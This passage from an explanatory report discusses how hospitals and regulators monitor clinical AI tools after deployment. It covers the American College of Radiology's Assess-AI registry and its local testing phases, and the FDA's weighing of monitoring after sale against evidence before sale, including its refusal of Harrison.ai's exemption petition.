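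Intensive care provides feedback within hours, but successful treatment can make a correct warning look wrong, as with the sepsis alarms. Suppose a tool gives 100 warnings and 60 are correct, meaning the patient would deteriorate without treatment. If staff prevent 30 of those deteriorations, only 30 warnings appear correct in the record. If they get better at responding and prevent 45, only 15 appear correct. The tool's apparent accuracy has halved only because the staff have improved, and a hospital that switched it off on that evidence might harm its patients.

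Clinicians can judge each warning using only what the record contained at the time, without knowing what happened next. This relies on their opinion, but it avoids counting a warning as wrong when acting on it prevented harm. Errors in a summary are easier to trace because the night nurse can report a missing change in sedation the same morning.

### What hospitals do now

Radiology has the most developed system for monitoring AI tools in use. The American College of Radiology runs a national registry called Assess-AI, which collects AI outputs, final reports and information about each scan, but not the images. It records the version of each tool, tracks whether the AI outputs agree with the final reports, and compares each hospital's results with national figures. In December 2025, 2,321 facilities were using the software platform that connects hospitals to the registry, though some may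 not have taken part in the registry itself.

The college describes local testing in three phases, which take some institutions three to six months. The tool first runs on cases with known answers, then on a limited number of current patients, and then across the department. The college also wants hospitals to reassess a tool after each version update. Repeating all three phases each time would leave little time between tests, so a hospital would need a shorter process for updates.

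If performance falls, the hospital can notify the vendor, audit the tool's output, suspend the tool or return to its previous version. That version may be unavailable if it relied on a cloud model that its developer has withdrawn.

In May 2026 the American College of Radiology approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. The *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* covers governance, local testing and monitoring, including for AI that the FDA does not regulate. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that the college expected to approve a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027. The college's existing recognition scheme relies on hospitals attesting that they have the right controls, according to AHRA, an association of imaging managers. An attestation shows that a hospital has a monitoring process without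 giving the error rate the process found.

These programmes were developed for software that detects specific findings. The American College of Radiology is now extending its approach to generative tools, and says its board chair gave a talk in June on monitoring models that produce output "in sentences".

Oncology and intensive care appear to have no comparable registry for generative AI. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance applies to all specialties and includes general recommendations that hospitals monitor AI tools after deployment.

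Oncology might gain the most from a registry, because pooling cases would shorten the long wait to collect enough of them. Fifty tumour boards with 20 cases a week each would reach 980 cases in about a week if they all used the same version of the tool. A problem confined to one hospital, such as an incomplete registration form, would not show up in the pooled figure. Somebody would also have to grade the cases, and the boards would have to agree on what counts as an error.

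### Less evidence before sale?

The FDA is asking whether closer monitoring after sale could make up for greater uncertainty beforehand. Crowell & Moring say the idea arises because early testing probably cannot capture everything that a device with variable outputs and changing components might do.

Innolitics makes the strongest case for accepting less testing before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a tool on one population, both fixed months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring can also catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in this argument, but the ageing models in the published studies support its first point. The American Hospital Association has suggested that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according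 to 24x7, a trade magazine for medical equipment managers.

In April 2026, the FDA refused Harrison.ai's request to let companies with one cleared radiology product sell certain others without prior review if they met conditions that included a monitoring plan. The petition covered software that detects, diagnoses or prioritises findings, not generative AI. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limitations of monitoring. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's view that an earlier clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient even in the processes used to develop the cleared device.

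Drafted text is harder to score than a mark on an image, so the FDA's doubts about monitoring should apply at least as strongly to generative tools. But the discussion paper would keep some testing before sale, whereas the petition would have removed the FDA's review altogether.

Radiologists also objected to the petition on practical grounds. The American College of Radiology (2026) said in its comments that members worried responsibility for safety would shift to hospitals and clinicians, who receive no dedicated payment for validation or monitoring. Small practices may lack the resources to check a tool themselves. The college asked the FDA, if it granted the petition, to require participation in an independent national registry. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in the outcome too, but independent data would address a weakness of monitoring by manufacturers.

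Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept the trade. Existing guidance allows data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this. The FDA may also need new legal powers to enforce the monitoring.

There is no agreement on who should check tools once they are in use. When the FDA asked earlier about monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups said reporting was the manufacturers' responsibility, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to Healthcare Dive. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes provider groups lobbying to make developers responsible for safety and performance.

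Judging by the audit figures, the checks should probably differ by specialty. If clinicians reviewed every case, 980 cases at a 2% error rate would include about 20 wrong outputs, whether they were X-ray drafts or cancer recommendations. A radiology department could find the problem in two days and recheck the images. A tumour board would need 49 weeks, and by then some of the patients would have had the wrong operation or radiation. Monitoring can therefore replace more of the early evidence for X-ray drafts than for cancer advice, provided the hospital decides in advance at what error rate it would switch the tool off.
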